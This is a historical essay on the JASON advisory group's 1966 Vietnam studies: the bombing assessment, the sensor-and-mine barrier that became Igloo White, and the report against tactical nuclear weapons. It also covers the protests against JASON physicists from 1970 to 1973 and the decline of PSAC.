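The newest part of Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign against North Vietnam, was an attack on the country's oil. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had been asking for it since the previous fall, and it began on June 29, 1966. By August 1 it had destroyed 70 percent of the country's large storage tanks but only 7 percent of its dispersed stores. These figures come from the chronology in *The Air War in North Vietnam*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, which newspapers revealed in 1971.

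JASON submitted four reports on August 29. The scientists found that, as of July, the bombing had had no measurable effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the fighting in the South. The country was mostly farmland and had few factories to destroy, and the Soviet Union and China replaced much of what it lost. Deitchman contributed a short paper on the war in the South. He argued that the United States could not win by attrition because the enemy started most of the fights and could therefore keep its losses in line with the number of young men it could recruit.

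Later assessments supported JASON's finding on bombing. Two weeks later the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency judged that the oil strikes had caused no evident shortage. A later study for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which drew on the Pentagon Papers, found that the bombing had met only one of its five goals. But JASON's finding was not new to the intelligence agencies. In early June, before the first oil strike, the CIA had estimated that losing the tanks would not stop Hanoi from supporting the war. JASON told McNamara much the same thing, but he could not easily suspect its members of defending an agency's position.

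John McNaughton, the assistant secretary who helped McNamara develop the war's strategy, was unhappy with the study's result. The scientists had told him that the figures for enemy casualties and infiltration were too uncertain to show whether the strategy was working. As Deitchman remembers it, McNaughton thought the study had failed because it had not proved that he had a winning strategy.

The military drew a different conclusion from the same poor data. In October the staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that combat statistics were "unreliable at best" and that a campaign's effects might take months or years to appear. They also argued that bombing in the North and fighting in the South were a single effort, so nobody could fairly judge the bombing alone. The Pentagon's intelligence agency broadly accepted this but noted that a reader "unwilling to depart from the relatively confined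 area of solid intelligence evidence" might object.

Both sides therefore agreed that the evidence was thin, but they disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The staff's argument has some merit, because a campaign can do damage that nobody can count. But it also made the bombing almost impossible to evaluate, since any lack of results could mean that more time was needed. A campaign that was losing aircraft and crews every week needed a stronger justification.

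### A barrier of mines and microphones

Deitchman and five JASON members, including Henry Kendall of MIT, sketched the barrier in one afternoon at the girls' school. Deitchman already knew what aircraft, mines and sensors the services had, which helps explain the speed. At Santa Barbara the group worked out the supply routes in detail. The Pentagon Papers print the barrier report's conclusions, but Deitchman regrets that they leave out this work, which he says established the layout of the trail system for the first time.

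The barrier would have one part against men on foot and another against trucks. Aircraft would scatter small mines across a strip running from the border between the two Vietnams into Laos, and drop microphones to pick up the explosions when men stepped on them. The scientists assumed that the North Vietnamese could clear the mines from the paths they used most, so the plan put more microphones there to detect groups of men directly. Microphones every mile or so along the roads would detect trucks. Crews in patrol planes would listen to the signals day and night and call in other aircraft to drop cluster bombs, which scatter bomblets. Aircraft would then drop new mines where the bombs had fallen.

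The barrier would have required some 20 million small mines a month. The scientists estimated that the whole system would cost about $800 million a year, most of it for mines and bombs. It would have no wall and hardly any troops, so it would depend on air attack as much as Rolling Thunder did. But the bombs would fall on thinly populated country in Laos and along the border instead of on the North's towns and industry.

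McNamara had read the reports before the scientists came to brief him in early September. He cut the presentation short and asked questions about pages he had marked, mostly on the barrier. He said the money spent on bombing did not seem to be producing results, and the barrier was something new he could try. On September 6 he flew to Zacharias's house on Cape Cod to discuss what the North Vietnamese might do to defeat it. According to Deitchman, the scientists told him the barrier had about one chance in twenty of succeeding, and he decided it was worth the risk.

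Deitchman does not explain what counted as success, and scientists rarely give odds that low for a plan they are recommending. But if Deitchman remembers the figure correctly, McNamara knew the barrier would probably fail. He could accept those odds because he believed the bombing was already failing.

### The barrier goes to the Pentagon

McNamara had asked the Joint Chiefs for their views on September 3, before the Cape Cod meeting. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, agreed on September 8 to a special project under Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird but did not want it to take money from other activities. Five days later Admiral Ulysses Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, ridiculed the idea. McNamara put Starbird in charge on September 15, 17 days after JASON had submitted its reports, a faster response than most summer studies of the 1950s had received.

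On October 14 McNamara advised President Johnson to build the barrier, hold the bombing at its current level and send only 40,000 more troops. He also proposed either pausing the bombing or shifting it away from the northern cities, to make negotiations easier. The Joint Chiefs disagreed with almost all of this in a memorandum the same day and asked for a "sharp knock" against the North. General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, seems to have reluctantly accepted the barrier by late October, but he opposed any cut in the bombing.

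The Air Force adapted to the plan. Between September and November, according to Aircrew Remembered, its headquarters staff worked with the other services on Combat Beaver, an air operation to support the barrier. The military had objected mostly over money and priorities. A service that feared losing sorties, or flights, to a new project could protect itself by supplying the sorties the project needed.

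### Igloo White

The government completed only the part of the barrier in Laos, which the Air Force ran from late 1967 under the name Igloo White. Aircraft dropped sensors that picked up sound or ground vibrations, and other aircraft circling above relayed the signals to a center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Analysts there used computers to estimate where trucks were heading and sent aircraft to attack them. Marines began a line of fortified posts near the border between North and South Vietnam but never finished it.

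The Marines also used the sensors at Khe Sanh, a base that North Vietnamese troops besieged in early 1968. Starbird's organization sent the base sensors meant for detecting men on foot. The Marine officer who directed its artillery had visited the scientists in Santa Barbara and knew how to use the sensors to find enemy positions and shell them. This was a much easier problem than a trail network. Deitchman says the sensors were "very instrumental" in ending the siege, but he is not a neutral judge, since he had helped to design the system and had carried messages about it from McNamara to Westmoreland. His claim is plausible because the sensors let gunners aim at troops they could not see, but very heavy bombing also supported the base, and the two effects are hard to separate.

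Estimates usually put Igloo White's cost at about $1 billion a year. That is not far above JASON's forecast, though the two figures cover different things.

The system's effectiveness is harder to judge. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged more than 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970 to 1971, but CIA analysts discounted such claims heavily. Pilots attacked at night and through trees, and a truck that the sensors stopped detecting might have been burning or just parked. The sensors also supplied much of the evidence about traffic. Gilster, in an evaluation published by the Air Force's university, charts the southbound trucks that sensors detected alongside the number of strikes in southern Laos. Such counts are useful for showing trends, but they could not measure how many men and goods moved on paths without sensors, which the North Vietnamese had a strong reason to find.

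North Vietnam undoubtedly lost trucks, drivers and time to Igloo White, but the system did not close the trail. In the spring of 1972 the North invaded the South with regular divisions and hundreds of tanks, and the supplies for part of that army had come through Laos. The United States shut the system down in 1973.

### An alternative to bombing

Members who worked on the barrier could defend their work by saying they had offered McNamara a substitute for bombing the North. Their critics in Science for the People called the barrier "an especially significant contribution" to the war. Both descriptions can be true, but the members' defense depends on whether the barrier replaced any bombing.

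For a few weeks it looked as though the barrier might restrain the bombing. On November 11 Johnson approved McNamara's small troop increase and ordered the air war held steady. McNamara wrote to Johnson again on November 17, arguing for the barrier as an alternative because the bombing had not reduced infiltration enough to matter. JASON had given McNamara a technical argument for restraint while the Chiefs were pressing hard for escalation. Without the barrier, the bombing might have expanded sooner, though nobody can show this.

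The restraint did not last. Heavy strikes hit civilian areas of Hanoi in mid-December, and after worldwide criticism Washington banned attacks near the city without the president's permission. In January 1967 Admiral Sharp sent the Joint Chiefs a list of new targets that, according to the Pentagon Papers, included seven power plants, ten war industries and twenty transport facilities. The next month Johnson approved mining North Vietnam's rivers and attacking its main steelworks. American aircraft hit the steelworks on March 10, Haiphong's power plants on April 20 and two fighter bases soon afterward, all before the sensors in Laos were working.

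Johnson stopped bombing the North in November 1968 to try to get peace talks moving, and the aircraft went to Laos, where the sensors helped them find targets. The barrier had become a way of directing a growing air campaign there.

The scientists might have foreseen some of this. A barrier made of bombs and mines could replace Rolling Thunder only if someone with enough authority ended Rolling Thunder, and McNamara could not do that alone. McNaughton's reaction suggests that the finding on bombing would have had even less effect if they had submitted it by itself, because it offered no alternative to an official who already doubted the strategy. McNamara used both reports in his argument to the president, but the government adopted the barrier and mostly ignored the finding.

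Because of secrecy, the JASON scientists who had judged the bombing ineffective could not say so in public as it expanded. Most Americans learned of their judgment only when newspapers began to print the Pentagon Papers in June 1971. By then JASON was associated with the barrier, and protesters would soon confront its members over it.

### "Toss in a nuke from time to time"

The third question of the 1966 session arose less officially, from Deitchman often hearing officers say that "a few nukes" would permanently close the Mu Gia Pass, on the border between North Vietnam and Laos. The road there ran along a steep hillside and was hard to hit, and the North Vietnamese quickly repaired any bomb damage.

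In *What is JASON?* (2003), Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, recalled a party in about the spring of 1966. He said that a high-ranking officer with access to Johnson had suggested it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time," to keep the enemy guessing. Dyson could not tell whether the officer was joking. In a 1998 interview for Web of Stories, Dyson named him as Maxwell Taylor, the retired general who had argued in the 1950s for forces able to fight limited wars and was then advising the president. No one else has confirmed this.

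Dyson decided to study the idea with three colleagues: Weinberg and two University of Chicago scientists, the chemist Robert Gomer and the physicist Courtenay Wright. Gomer thought that he had been the main instigator, while Deitchman suspected that McNamara had encouraged the scientists. Both accounts could be true, since McNamara agreed to JASON's program for the summer and may well have wanted someone to answer the talk.

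Gomer writes in *What is JASON?* that the authors set out to show that using the weapons would be "immoral folly" but realized that moral arguments would "cut little ice" with the people in power. Weinberg thought that ethical arguments would make readers doubt the group's impartiality, and that officials would consider themselves as able as the authors to make moral judgments. He calls the analysis honest but admits that its conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning" and that he would not have helped to write it otherwise.

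### The military case against nuclear weapons

The four men spent three man-months on the work, and IDA printed the report in March 1967. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967) covers only tactical use, meaning attacks on military targets in the combat zone that avoided civilian casualties as far as possible. The four assumed that the war would not spread into an exchange between the superpowers' homelands. They first asked what the weapons would achieve if only the United States used them.

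| Target | What the weapons could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | Kill many if they massed | The enemy moved in small groups under trees; cluster bombs were better value against men in the open |
| Base areas in the South | Destroy deep tunnels | Patrols had to find each tunnel to within a few hundred feet; fallout might reach Saigon or Cambodia |
| Bridges | Destroy them thoroughly | A new guided missile with ordinary explosive might do almost as well |
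| Airfields | Close the ten still working in the North | Few; these were ideal targets |
| Passes and forest trails | Block them by blowing down trees | Workers could reopen most within a month or two |

Finding targets was the main difficulty, and bigger bombs would not solve it. In an Army exercise, a two-seat plane flew eight times over targets such as a tank company and an artillery battery without spotting any of them. Forest trails were the most promising targets, but as the scientists put it, "a tree can only be blown down once." After men had cut a path through the fallen trunks, the trunks would shelter them from the next explosion. The scientists could only roughly estimate how long the clearing would take. They assumed that each worker could clear ten feet of trail a day, because one foot seemed too low and a hundred too high.

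Radioactive fallout might have kept the routes closed for longer, and here the scientists could calculate. If a bomb's fallout covers a strip of ground evenly, the dose to a man walking across it is roughly

dose = 60,000 × Y ÷ (L × V × T^1.2)

in rem, a unit of radiation dose. Y is the explosive yield from nuclear fission in megatons, L the length of the strip in miles, V the man's speed in miles per hour and T the number of days since the explosion. The depth of the strip drops out, because spreading the same fallout over a deeper strip weakens it but makes the crossing longer.

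A man walking across at three miles an hour after two weeks would receive about 800 × Y ÷ L rem. The group assumed that soldiers could accept a dose of 40 rem, so keeping them out would take more than one megaton for every 20 miles, renewed every two weeks. A 100-mile barrier would use at least 130 megatons a year. People living 200 miles downwind would receive about 30 rem every two weeks when the wind blew toward them. If it did so half the time, they would receive some 400 rem in a year, about ten times the dose to a soldier crossing the barrier once. The scientists concluded that any fallout barrier strong enough to stop soldiers would be a lethal threat to everyone living within 200 miles.

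The JASON group then turned to war games that made nuclear weapons look much more effective. In one played at RAND in 1961, 310,000 enemy troops invaded Laos and Thailand, and 208 nuclear weapons killed 140,000 of them in 30 days. The players had sent the invaders through the mountain passes within a few days, which made them easy targets. The group thought that RAND's estimates were probably about ten times too high and preferred games by the Research Analysis Corporation, an Army contractor, whose players let the enemy react sensibly. Even those games covered only a few days of fighting, because each day took many days to play out. The group expected that a game covering years of fighting would reach a stalemate, with the enemy back in the forest and each new bomb achieving less than the last.

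The group estimated that a nuclear version of Rolling Thunder would need about 3,000 weapons a year. It based this on the number of sorties flown in the campaign's first year and a RAND estimate that one weapon was equivalent to about 12 ordinary attack sorties. Even with that many weapons, supplies would move by bicycle and on people's backs.

The second half of the study covered enemy nuclear retaliation. American forces in South Vietnam were concentrated in 14 large bases, with about 70 target areas containing men, aircraft and fuel. About a hundred ten-kiloton weapons, each somewhat smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, could practically destroy their ability to fight. The Viet Cong, the Communist guerrillas in the South, had no such concentrations. The scientists described how guerrillas might drive a bomb into the helicopter base at An Khe in a captured American truck, or tow one into Da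 Nang harbor behind an underwater sled. Stronger shelters could protect many of the troops for roughly a tenth of what the bases had cost, but building them would signal to the enemy that Washington expected nuclear war.

This part of the study assumes that the Soviet Union or China, the only possible suppliers, would give the guerrillas nuclear weapons. China could have given only a few, and the group admitted that both countries might be too afraid of a general war to supply any. The group also assumed that Soviet engineers could make lighter warheads, because the smallest then known weighed about 1,000 pounds, far too heavy for men on foot. The first half of the study does not depend on these assumptions, and it found that American use of nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage even if nobody retaliated with them.

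*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* was an argument against using the weapons, supported by honest calculation. Its authors conceded that airfields were ideal targets and that the weapons could be decisive if a million Chinese soldiers marched into Southeast Asia in a mass, though they thought a smaller, scattered force more likely. Propaganda would probably have left out these concessions. They also called nearly all their conclusions tentative and asked professional experts to check them. But they generally resolved uncertainties against the weapons, and they went beyond the technical analysis their introduction promised. In a section on politics, they warned that Japan might abandon its treaty obligations and that the political effects "could be catastrophic." In another, they warned that Arab extremists might use a bomb on Tel Aviv or that guerrillas might wreck the Panama Canal.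 Officials who read the study had no way of knowing how firmly its authors had held their view beforehand.

### Silence, then release

Dyson remembered no official reaction to the report, which "disappeared from sight," and Weinberg never learned whether anyone had seriously considered using the weapons. Deitchman believes the study worked. He had heard talk of using the weapons before the summer of 1966 but heard none when he returned to the Pentagon that fall, and he inferred that McNamara had stopped it.

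The evidence for this is weak. Deitchman did not remember McNamara discussing the nuclear study at the briefing, and Harold Brown, who had been the Pentagon's research chief until about that time, did not recall hearing of it. Talk of using nuclear weapons also resumed. On February 1, 1968, with Khe Sanh under siege, General Wheeler asked Sharp to have planners look at nuclear options for relieving the base. The encyclopedia article *JASON (advisory group)* reports a stronger claim by a man named MacDonald, that the report's "grim picture" had a major effect on both Johnson and McNamara. That is hard to reconcile with what the JASON scientists who wrote the report knew. Levi writes in *JASON's Tactical Lessons* that the government shelved the idea of using nuclear weapons after the report, but that nobody knows how seriously officials had considered it. Officials had many other reasons to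 avoid them, and the report notes wide agreement among military experts that using them would not be worth the political damage.

The report's title caused trouble for the scientists who wrote it. The list of JASON's report titles was not secret, so people could learn that Dyson and his colleagues had written about nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia but not that they had argued against using them. In 1968 a student who had planned to work with Gomer said publicly that he could not. Weinberg could not explain himself until the government released the text.

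Secrecy also withheld a history that Dyson thought more useful than his own work. It was part of Project Oregon Trail, the Army study that the group had used for its war games, and it covered limited wars, most of them colonial. The historians had found that an imperial power usually lost when it spent most of its money on fighting and usually won when it spent more on improving people's lives. Dyson saw no military reason to keep this secret and thought that making it public might have changed the strategy in Vietnam.

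The Nautilus Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California, requested the nuclear report in 1998 and obtained it from the Pentagon in December 2002, with some weapon details removed. The Los Angeles Times article *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today* gives the wait as 19 years, which would imply an earlier request. The institute published the report in March 2003, less than two weeks before the United States invaded Iraq and while Washington was debating new nuclear weapons for destroying underground bunkers. Weinberg hoped that this interest would go no further than the idea of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam had.

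The argument was now public, and a senator misstated it in a statement against any first use of nuclear weapons, printed in the Congressional Record (2003) for March 10. The statement credits the JASON scientists with arguing that American nuclear planning could give other countries and terrorists a pretext to build or acquire their own bombs. Dyson and colleagues had warned about what would follow if the United States used the weapons, but had made no such claim about planning.

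## The protests against JASON members, 1970 to 1973

By the fall of 1967 the scientists who advised the Pentagon on the barrier could see that it would add to the bombing of North Vietnam instead of replacing it. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011), a dissertation that draws on their letters, shows how close they came to quitting. Fredrik Zachariasen, a JASON physicist at Caltech, recalled that he and several others wanted the advisory committee to resign together. George Kistiakowsky, its most prominent member, thought each man should follow his own conscience.

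Kistiakowsky resigned from the committee on January 13, 1968, as McNamara was preparing to leave the Pentagon. He then sent about a hundred colleagues a letter that explained his views on the war and hinted at his resignation. Some seventy wrote back in support and one attacked him, but most of his supporters explained why they were keeping their own posts. David Caldwell, a JASON member on the same committee, thought he would achieve just as little from outside. Wolfgang Panofsky had wondered whether he could do more good inside or outside the government and feared that "neither appears too promising." After President Johnson announced that he would not run again, the rest of the committee stayed on, hoping for a new policy.

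### How outsiders learned about JASON

Newspapers began writing about the barrier in late 1967, and some JASON members faced awkward questions from colleagues. IDA told the members to pass questions about the group to its secretary. It also assured them that universities had no say in their consulting, and that keeping classified papers in a campus safe was no different from "locking one's desk."

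Students were already objecting to military work at their universities. According to the pamphlet reprinted in Parallel Narratives, the first student protests against IDA took place in 1967 at Princeton, where the institute had a communications research center. At MIT, large demonstrations eventually led the university to give up the Draper Laboratory, which worked for the Pentagon. These campaigns were mostly about contracts and buildings, but JASON interested the protesters because its members, many of them famous, taught in the departments where the protesters studied.

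In 1970 the Student Mobilization Committee, an antiwar group, published the secret minutes of a 1967 JASON summer meeting on insurgency in Thailand. The minutes recorded Murray Gell-Mann asking how "increasing police density or ear cutting, or other negatives" affected villagers' attitudes. He was asking about the effects of such methods, not proposing them, but the minutes showed a physicist discussing them calmly. The same year a research group in Berkeley printed a list of 43 JASON members. When the Pentagon Papers revealed the barrier plan in June 1971, protesters already had the names of people they could ask about it.

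Some European physicists had a particular reason to be angry, because they had studied the kind of bomb that JASON's barrier plan called for. *JASON in Europe*, a history of the protests (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023), describes the work of Marcello Cini of Rome and Jean-Pierre Vigier of France for the International War Crimes Tribunal, an unofficial body that the philosopher Bertrand Russell set up in 1966 to examine American conduct in Vietnam. The two physicists concluded that fragmentation bombs could not destroy concrete or steel and were designed mainly to kill people. JASON's plan called for 10,000 clusters of such bombs every month.

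### Columbia, April 1972

The protesters' lists of JASON members included five physicists at Columbia University: Norman Christ, Henry Foley, Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Malvin Ruderman. In the spring of 1972, activists handed out leaflets at the physics building and picketed some of the professors' homes. The activists belonged to Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action (SESPA), the radical group that published the magazine Science for the People.

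On April 24 a larger group, including professors from twenty colleges and universities in the New York area, occupied Pupin Hall, the physics building. In Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation* (1972), they said they were protesting against the growing air war and Columbia professors' work for JASON. They did not ask the university to fire anyone, but wanted to appeal to the JASON members' consciences. The occupation was part of a campus strike, with protesters holding six buildings at its peak, according to the UPI news report *Evict More Columbia Protesters* (1972).

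The occupation ended on Friday, April 28, when about 40 students who opposed it forced their way in and scuffled with about 50 protesters. UPI's *Students Evict Protesters* (1972) quotes a strike spokesman as saying that the protesters left after obtaining some research files. The occupiers' group also published extracts from Army letters to Columbia, without explaining how it got them. In one from 1964, an Army research office told the chairman of the physics department that it might be able to support work at the university in return for his help. The letters show that the Army and the university did each other favors, but they contain little about JASON.

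On the day the occupation ended, Foley and Ruderman defended JASON in a full-page advertisement in the student newspaper. They wrote that members chose their own problems and worked as individuals, that JASON had condemned the bombing in 1966, and that military research would go on without them. The occupiers answered, correctly, that the two men had made JASON's work on the war look like a single episode. In the summer of 1967 JASON studied the barrier again and planned sessions on pacification, night operations and Thailand. In August 1966 Ruderman, Lederman and a third colleague had also proposed tiny darts tipped with an anesthetic, for use by police forces and by American troops in Vietnam, which they hoped would spare civilians.

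Foley and Ruderman had a better case on who chose the problems. The occupiers insisted that McNamara had ordered the barrier study, but the scientists had approached him first. This only partly helps the members, because people who choose a problem are more responsible for it than people who are assigned it.

### Paris, Cargèse, Varenna and Trieste

Gell-Mann arrived at the Collège de France in Paris at 5 p.m. on June 13 to lecture on quarks. Activists from the university at Orsay read out a leaflet about his work for JASON and asked him about Vietnam. He would not discuss it and left the hall at 5:19. The activists boasted that no lecturer had ever before been prevented from speaking at the Collège. But the newspaper Le Monde reported that he then spoke to a much smaller audience in another room (reprinted in Weinrub, 1972, *European Confrontation Spoils Jason's Summer Vacation*).

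The next confrontation was at a summer school in Cargèse, Corsica, where Sidney Drell of Stanford was due to lecture on July 24. Twenty of the thirty students present had signed a protest against scientists' work for JASON. Drell offered to discuss JASON at any time after his first physics lecture, but the students wanted the discussion first. According to a Physics Today report, he asked students to stand if they wanted him to begin the lecture, and only about five did. The director closed the school a week early because of the dispute.

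In August nearly everyone at a summer school on the history of physics in Varenna, Italy, signed the statement condemning colleagues who had worked on the war. When the physicist Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond sent the text to American activists, he wrote that the signers included the presidents of the European and Italian physical societies. The participants also persuaded the organizers to give up a NATO grant. Nature refused to print the statement on the grounds that the subject was outside its "parish."

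The statement drew much less support in the United States. At a physics conference in Illinois that September, only 21 of more than 700 people signed it, most of them Europeans, according to Science for the People (1972). Weinrub wondered whether American physicists were afraid of JASON's elite or did similar work themselves. Yet in a 1969 survey of university teachers that Bridger cites, 67 percent of physicists opposed the war, as did 80 percent of the most productive physicists at elite universities. Many of them evidently did not think that opposing the war required them to condemn their colleagues.

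The largest confrontation took place in Trieste, Italy, where a conference partly sponsored by NATO met from September 18 to 25 to honor the physicist Paul Dirac on his seventieth birthday. The organizers refused to withdraw their invitations to JASON members. About 300 people confronted Eugene Wigner, John Wheeler, Charles Townes, Steven Weinberg and Elliott Montroll and called them war criminals. Only Wigner replied, saying, "I am flattered by your accusations." Ienna and Turchetti write that the conference could not take place, but the Berkeley activists, citing Le Monde, reported that it moved to a suburb, where 100 riot police kept the protesters away.

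Weinberg was an odd target, since he had stayed out of the barrier work and had helped write the nuclear report. On their posters, the Orsay protesters accused everyone on the 1970 membership list of taking direct part in genocide, even Richard Blankenbecler, who had left JASON because of the war. Secrecy made such mistakes almost inevitable, but the protesters still had no evidence about what many of the people they accused had done.

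In July the French physicist Alfred Kastler had raised another objection, asking the Orsay activists whether they would also boycott Andrei Sakharov, who had worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb before campaigning for arms control. They could fairly have answered that Sakharov had spoken out in public, as they wanted JASON's members to do.

### "Science Against the People"

The most detailed attack on JASON came from SESPA's Berkeley branch in December 1972. The branch's best-known member, Charles Schwartz, had been trying for years to get physicists to debate the military uses of their work. In 1967 Physics Today refused to print his letter on the subject, and the American Physical Society then rejected a rule change that would have let members debate political questions.

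Schwartz and his colleagues interviewed the JASON physicists Kenneth Watson, Townes, Donald Glaser and Marvin Goldberger between May and July 1972 for the pamphlet "Science Against the People". They sent each man a draft. Glaser and Goldberger returned comments, some of which went into the final text, so the accounts of their interviews are fairly reliable. Watson replied that he had agreed to meet only on condition that he would listen and the activists would talk. Townes said that nearly every sentence contained substantial errors and raised the possibility of libel, but he would not identify any of the errors, even when they asked again. The pamphlet's accounts of the Watson and Townes interviews are therefore in dispute.

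The critics argued that a scientist who knowingly helps a war shares responsibility for the consequences of that help, however good his motives. JASON's members could not claim ignorance, because they had read secret reports on Vietnam that the public never saw. In their critics' view, it was not enough for each member to consult his own conscience, because his advice could lead to people's deaths and secrecy prevented anyone else from questioning it. Members also drew on discoveries that belonged to all scientists and on the reputation of their universities, so they owed an account of their work to other scientists, their universities and the public.

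The Columbia protesters added that by defending JASON, Foley and Ruderman gave it respectability and helped it survive. They argued that the Pentagon would lose something it badly needed if leading scientists refused to help. John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, had told the Senate in 1969 that independent experts were central to American technical superiority.

The argument about responsibility is strong for the barrier, because the scientists who designed it specified the mines and bombs themselves. But an open letter before the Trieste conference also claimed, without giving evidence, that JASON had advised on plastic fragmentation bombs and on the laser-guided bombs then hitting North Vietnam's dikes. Townes had done the research that led to the laser, and according to the disputed interview he said he had not worked on the bombs. Blaming him for the bombs would imply that scientists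 are responsible for any later use of their discoveries, which is a much broader claim than the one about the barrier.

### The members' replies

Drell answered SESPA's questions in public when he came to Berkeley in October 1972. He said the government needed critics on the inside as well as the outside, and that he was one of the insiders. His argument depends on officials listening to such critics, and over Vietnam they mostly did not.

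Bridger describes how, in the spring of 1968, a PSAC panel that included Goldberger advised against expanding the bombing of North Vietnam but also made six technical recommendations, including more work on laser-guided bombs. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, accepted the technical recommendations and rejected the panel's conclusions. Johnson told his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, that he did not regard bombing as a matter of science. Rostow then handled the report by asking about the six recommendations, because few people objected to them. Glaser had a similar complaint about the 1966 study, which he called "a con job" because officials "used us technically but didn't listen to us."

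Members also claimed to have prevented something worse. Gloria Lubkin's October 1972 article in Physics Today, "Protesters Harass Jason Physicists", helped popularize the idea that JASON had made the war more humane. The usual examples are the nuclear study, which is not known to have changed any official's mind, and the barrier. Goldberger blamed the military for making the barrier "an add on, and not a substitute" for the bombing. That is a reasonable defense of the men who proposed the barrier in 1966.

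The defense that members expected the sensor program to reduce the air war is much weaker for those who continued to advise on it. General John Deane, who ran the program, told Congress in June 1971 that the Pentagon had planned to close it, but that members of its scientific advisory committee had persuaded Foster to keep it. Three of the six men Deane named, Garwin, Caldwell and JASON's chairman Harold Lewis, were on the critics' list of JASON members. The program's new purpose was to provide sensors for use around the world. By then the sensors had been guiding bombers in Laos for about three years, so these advisers could hardly still have expected the program to reduce the air war.

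Glaser defended the work more simply, saying smart scientists make better weapons than dumb ones. But if a war is wrong, as Goldberger thought this one was, better weapons may make it worse. Glaser said he disagreed with American policy in Vietnam but supported America's wider role in the world, and he kept his clearance in case he wanted to return to government work. For someone with his views, advising the government could still make sense, even if the advice on Vietnam had turned out badly.

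Townes and others also claimed a right to consult in private. Townes warned SESPA that publishing his interview could damage academic freedom. Schwartz and his colleagues replied that academic freedom existed to protect unpopular scholars from the powerful, not to hide the paid work that powerful professors did for the Pentagon. Universities allowed such consulting, so the members were within their rights, but that does not settle whether they should have taken the work.

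The members' complaint about harassment was stronger. Lewis refused to correct SESPA's membership list and wrote to Schwartz on October 4, 1972, that a family had received anonymous calls threatening the children's lives. Schwartz and Martin Brown answered that it was "absurd" to compare these calls with the killing of millions of Asians, but said that SESPA did not advocate threats. They were right about the difference in scale, but people who publish names in a heated campaign should expect some readers to misuse them.

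JASON's members disagreed about the protests and about the group's work on Vietnam. When Lévy-Leblond, Cini and three others wrote to Physics Today that the members' influence was an illusion, Drell dismissed the letter as a demand for "political and moral purification." Freeman Dyson thought it deserved a reasoned answer, and said he was proud of his advice against nuclear weapons. Privately, he told a French colleague that the barrier's objectives were "illusory." Hans Bethe contrasted Drell, who was willing to discuss his work, with Gell-Mann, who was not, and placed Wheeler and Wigner apart from both, on the "far right." The astronomer Edwin Salpeter, who had recently left JASON, saw its work on Vietnam as the lesser of two evils, because he had hoped its advice would help avoid nuclear war.

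Journalists and activists continued to argue over who had invented the barrier. In February 1973 Deborah Shapley wrote in Science that the idea came from a Harvard law professor working with defense planners, and that JASON had only endorsed it. Goldberger also credited the law professor, Roger Fisher, with the original suggestion, but JASON's group turned it into a detailed design with quantities and costs. The critics overstated JASON's part in the 1966 study by describing all 47 scientists as JASON members, when many belonged to the Cambridge group.

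### Who left, and the move to SRI

As far as the published record shows, nobody resigned from JASON at any of these confrontations. Most of the known departures came earlier and had other causes. Blankenbecler had stopped coming and Kistiakowsky had quit the barrier committee because of the war itself. Glaser had taken no part in JASON since 1966, although he had not formally resigned. Goldberger's last full summer was 1967, and he remained an adviser to the steering committee. Henry Kendall's years in JASON ended in 1973, but he had opposed a mass resignation in 1967, and the timing alone does not show that the protests drove him out.

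Outsiders could learn little about who belonged to JASON. In December 1972 Schwartz and his fellow critics named 41 members, after removing four people from the 1970 list and adding two. Lewis had told them that the earlier list had more correct names than wrong ones, but not by an overwhelming margin. JASON held its 1972 summer study as usual, and a woman named Kris worked there as the switchboard operator, according to the personal web page *JASON summer job at Bishop School*.

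The protests may have made recruiting harder, but JASON was worried about recruiting before they began. In the spring of 1967 its steering committee, concerned about low productivity, wanted to bring in younger members and stop them from "becoming senior scientific statesmen too fast." In March 1968, after Kistiakowsky's resignation, the journalist Daniel Greenberg wrote in Science that the Pentagon was finding it increasingly difficult to attract top scientists. To show that the protests made this worse, a historian would need a record of how many people JASON invited before and after 1972, and how many refused.

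In 1973 JASON left IDA for the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. The move came within about a year of the confrontations, which may have contributed to it. IDA had reason to be tired of the publicity, and it had spent years reassuring universities and members about its work. But students had been protesting against IDA since 1967, and JASON had stayed for six more years. The move also changed little that the protesters had objected to, because the Pentagon's research agency remained JASON's main sponsor and the members still needed clearances.

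## Missile defense, the supersonic airliner and the end of PSAC

When Lyndon Johnson became president in November 1963, he inherited Donald Hornig, the science adviser Kennedy had just chosen. Hornig was a Princeton chemist who had worked at Los Alamos during World War II. According to Simmons, his memos were so long and technical that Johnson's staff had to write short ones explaining them. Hornig also tried to protect basic research from the cuts that the Vietnam War forced, and Johnson was furious with him for supporting programs that, as the president saw it, helped "draft dodgers" hide in graduate schools.

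PSAC's members kept writing long studies through these years, on pollution, the oceans and the world's food supply. The Office of Science and Technology (OST), which Kennedy had created in 1962 to give the science adviser a permanent staff, surveyed the country's energy. In January 1975 Eugene Skolnikoff and Harvey Brooks, who had both served in this system, wrote in Science that these studies had foreseen almost every crisis of the 1970s but had changed very little. They blamed the scientists as well as the politicians. The energy study, for example, did not explain how a shortage might damage the economy or weaken American foreign policy, because the people who wrote it thought these matters were outside their competence.

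### Other people to ask

PSAC lost influence on defense partly because the government had acquired other experts. Eisenhower had created the post of director of defense research and engineering at the Pentagon on PSAC's advice, and the first director, Herbert York, came from PSAC. Robert McNamara added a staff of civilian analysts who compared weapons by cost and effect. At the White House, the National Security Council's staff kept growing. Skolnikoff and Brooks write that no national security adviser after 1960 was fully comfortable with PSAC's role in defense.

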